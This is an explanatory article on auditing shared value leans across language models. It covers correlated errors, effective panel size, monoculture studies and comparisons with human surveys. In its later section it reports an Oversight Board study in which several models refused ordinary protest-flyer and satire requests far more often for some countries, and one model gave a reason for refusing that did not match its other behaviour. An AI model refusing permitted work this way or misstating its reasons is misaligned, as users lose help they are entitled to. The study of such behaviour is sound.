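In the worked example, three of the five models put ambition ahead of family duty, but that majority doesn't show that their answer is correct. Majority voting can work well on factual questions. If each of five models has an independent 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the models tend to make the same mistakes. The calculation also needs a correct answer that exists independently of the vote. When the facts allow either recommendation, "70% right" has no clear meaning, however many models are counted.

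The majority also depends on which models the auditor includes. Ten of the twelve models in Zhang and colleagues' panel came from two companies. If an auditor replaced models C and D with two that scored 5 for family duty and 2 for ambition, the majority would favour the parents, even though the user's situation was the same. Choosing one model per company or per country would produce other majorities, and none of them would show what the people who live with the advice think.

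An outlier may be wrong, and a model that tells an undecided voter whom to choose probably is. But an outlier may also be the only model on the panel that reflects a particular user's beliefs. Buyl and colleagues think a variety of viewpoints among models can be healthy, and suggest that regulators try to stop a few companies from dominating the market, rather than try to enforce neutrality. If developers retrained their models to match the majority, the disagreement score for the job question would fall below 1.5, even though the question would be just as open.

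## What does comparison miss when the models agree?

Suppose five models advise the user with the job offer, and a judge gives every reply a 5 for ambition and a 1 for family duty. The standard deviation on each scale is 0, so the disagreement score is also 0 and nobody flags the question. The disagreement score would also be 0 if every reply had earned a 3 on both scales.

We can write model *i*'s score as

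*s*<sub>i</sub> = *r* + *L* + *e*<sub>i</sub>

where *r* is the average answer in some reference population, *L* is the lean that all the models share, and *e*<sub>i</sub> is that model's own departure from the others. Since *r* and *L* are the same for every model, the spread of the scores depends only on *e*<sub>i</sub>. Raising *L* from 0 to 3 changes every answer and leaves the disagreement score exactly where it was. A shared lean, such as the common preference for Japan and the United States as examples, can therefore pass through a comparison unnoticed.

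### Ten American models and ten Chinese ones

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues tested whether models from rival countries lean towards the same values. They gave two questionnaires to ten American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The other consisted of 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified.

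The researchers compared the models with 517 Chinese and 515 American participants on the moral questionnaire, and with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents on the survey. They rescaled the ratings so that each person's and each model's ratings averaged zero, then calculated how similar each model's pattern of ratings was to each person's. On this measure, 1 means the patterns match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

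All the models answered the survey questions more like American respondents than like Chinese ones, with similarity scores that were on average 0.30 higher for Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American models (about 0.315).

English prompts can't explain this result, because the team compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers to Chinese prompts. Across all conditions, matching the prompt's language to the respondents' raised similarity by 0.042, and telling the model it had the respondents' nationality raised it by 0.038.

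Five models refused some of the survey questions when given no nationality, so the 0.30 figure comes from the other 15. The moral questionnaire covers all 20 models, but it doesn't distinguish well between Chinese and American participants. Even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese participants.

Much of the gap on the survey comes from a few topics. The models and the American respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming state benefits as less justifiable. None of the 19 questions is about looking after parents, so the study doesn't show how these models would weigh that against the job abroad.

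### How Chinese and American models can still differ

Chinese and American models can differ, as Negru and colleagues found, and still share a lean. The 0.03 difference on the survey is also in the expected direction, but it is only a tenth of the 0.30 gap. A study that compared models only with one another would miss that larger gap.

Haslett and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), which found individualist values in two American models and collectivist values in two Chinese ones. The comparison's only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, too few to show how closely the Chinese models matched Chinese opinion.

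What a comparison reveals also depends on the topic. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for yes-or-no opinions on governments and their leaders. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a favourable answer about China in all 60 cases where it answered, while Grok 4 Fast did so in 2% of 60 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3% of 31. Comparing these models would reveal disagreement about the Chinese government, but might reveal none about casual sex or corporal punishment.

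### Shared mistakes on questions with right answers

Researchers can measure shared errors more precisely when a question has a right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a Stanford leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time if they chose at random. The models picked the same one 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

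Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models were also more alike, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a value judgement. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and compared the differences across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because subtracting the same person's rating from both models' ratings introduces that person's quirks into both results.

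*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found even higher correlations in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 questions that had already been settled. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen.

Part of such a correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters independently give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, both will be off by 50 percentage points in the same direction on every toss. Their errors will correlate perfectly, although neither has made a mistake.

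### How many independent models is a panel worth?

When models' errors are correlated, adding another model gives less new information than it seems to. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets out a standard way to calculate this. Suppose each model's score has variance σ² and every pair of models has correlation ρ. The average of *n* scores then has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

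The average of *m* independent scores has variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Twelve models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 12 / 7.6, or about 1.6, independent models. The last column of the table shows 1/ρ, the upper limit for a panel of any size.

| Correlation ρ | 3 models | 5 models | 12 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
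| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula is only approximate when some pairs of models are more alike than others. The 60% from the Stanford leaderboard can't be used as ρ because it is a rate of agreement, not a correlation. Spiro puts the effective number of the three forecasting models at about 1.3, but the formula gives 1.2 with their average correlation of 0.77.

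*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The effective number of independent models was also about two when the models had to choose the better of two replies.

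Correlations measured on factual tasks may not hold for values. Models that make the same mistakes in logic could still disagree about family duty, and the answers about China show that models can differ widely on one topic while agreeing on others. To estimate ρ for values, an auditor would have to measure how each model's answers to many value questions differ from a reference population's, then correlate those differences between models.

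Even that would miss a lean of constant size. If every model is exactly two points more individualist than the population on every question, the departures never vary, so a correlation can't detect them. Adding models to a panel averages out their individual quirks but doesn't reduce *L*.

### Why models from different companies end up alike

Developers train on much of the same web text. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated the likelihood of events most in roughly the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned this pattern from human writing, although five subject areas are too few to establish it.

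Companies also tune their models with similar methods and aims. They reveal little about this training, so Haslett and colleagues only speculate that training models to be harmless could explain why the models, like Americans, rate statements about care so highly.

Some developers use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. Experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that this can pass on the teacher's values even when the training data contain no opinions. If two companies use the same teacher, their models could come to share a skew that neither company chose.

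Distillation between competitors may be common. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and their accusations concern copied abilities, not values. Distillation also can't fully explain why models share a skew, because it doesn't explain how the teacher model acquired it.

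### How much agreement is too much?

If two models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they will match on 58%. But if half the questions are easy, with each model right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 45% of the time, the models will match more often. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but with independent errors within each half, they match on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% in total. An analyst who expected 58% would find excess agreement that disappears after allowing for difficulty.

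In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that this choice of baseline can overturn published results. When they reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, and accounted for the difficulty of each question, the excess correlations shrank sharply and some became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent. Nobody knows a question's true difficulty, so Jo and colleagues had to estimate it from how many models got the question wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlations almost disappeared, but they reappeared as other companies' models were added.

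The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. For the Stanford leaderboard, the researchers can't tell whether the models are truly alike. For the other leaderboard, they conclude that some excess similarity exists, because the models cluster by developer rather than by what they are good at. They recommend choosing a baseline for theoretical reasons and checking whether other reasonable baselines give the same result.

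A similar dispute concerns free text. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They called the wider pattern an "Artificial Hivemind". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest used many different images, and answers about time were among the least varied across 12 topics.

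The original study treated two answers as converging if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also passed this threshold, because both answers responded to the same prompt. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of their similarity. But neither team collected metaphors from people, so we don't know whether people would choose the river metaphor less often than the models do.

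Human answers are a sensible baseline for value questions, though the auditor still has to decide whose answers to use. If twenty models all give the answer that theft is wrong, that isn't evidence of a shared lean when nearly all people give the same answer.

### Comparing the models with people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing. For each request, participants chose among several replies that expressed different values. The models wrote their own replies, and GPT-4o rated which values each reply favoured.

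Preferences varied widely within every country, and many people preferred traditional replies or ones that put security first. In English, the 21 models' replies were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi. Comparing only the models' English replies would have shown few differences between them.

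The models could produce the missing views when asked. On average, only 15% of sets of four separate replies from the same model contained at least one traditional reply. Asking for four replies at once that represented "diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. An auditor could use such a request to find considerations that every model's default answer leaves out, though it wouldn't show how many people hold each view.

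Another check is to add a model trained on local text. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) found that most Western models leaned towards American values, but a small Llama model with extra Chinese training leaned towards Chinese ones. The training text seems to matter more than where the developer is based. DeepSeek was the most indulgent of the four models that Negru and colleagues compared. They had expected the opposite from a Chinese model, and suggest that its developer may have had international users in mind. An auditor should therefore compare a supposedly local model with local people before relying on it to represent them.

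### Changing only the country

An auditor can also reveal some shared leans by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the country they name. In March 2026, the Oversight Board asked its ten models to make a protest flyer criticising a leader or institution, or to write a limerick satirising one. It used the same wording for targets in ten places. Five actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers sent each request five times, in English.

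The models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The table gives the rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
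| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick come from three different companies, but each refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places. An auditor who compared only those refusal rates would have found no difference between the models. Changing the country shows that all three refused almost no requests about other places.

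The gap isn't necessarily a bias, because helping someone protest in Thailand could put them in more danger than in Chile. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, but the prompts didn't include that information, and the flyer request began with the statement that there was a protest in the country concerned. Someone who puts the user's safety first might want the model to be more careful with the Thai request.

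Safety doesn't explain all the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, in one case with the explanation that it couldn't make one about him "or any other political leader". But it made all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused. Taiwan also had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, despite strong protections for free speech. The Board couldn't determine whether the gap came from training data, alignment tuning or deliberate restrictions.

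Auditors may also need to vary the language of their questions. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, it answered that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese, it said that this depends on the definition. The researchers link such differences to government influence on the text that models learn from. The same influence could affect models from several companies, and a test in English might not reveal it.

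Paired prompts reveal a lean only if it changes with the country. If every model tells 80% of users to take the job abroad, whether they write from Norway or Nigeria, the paired prompts show no gap and the disagreement score is close to zero. The auditor has to ask Norwegians and Nigerians what they would advise to find out whether the models' advice leans away from theirs.
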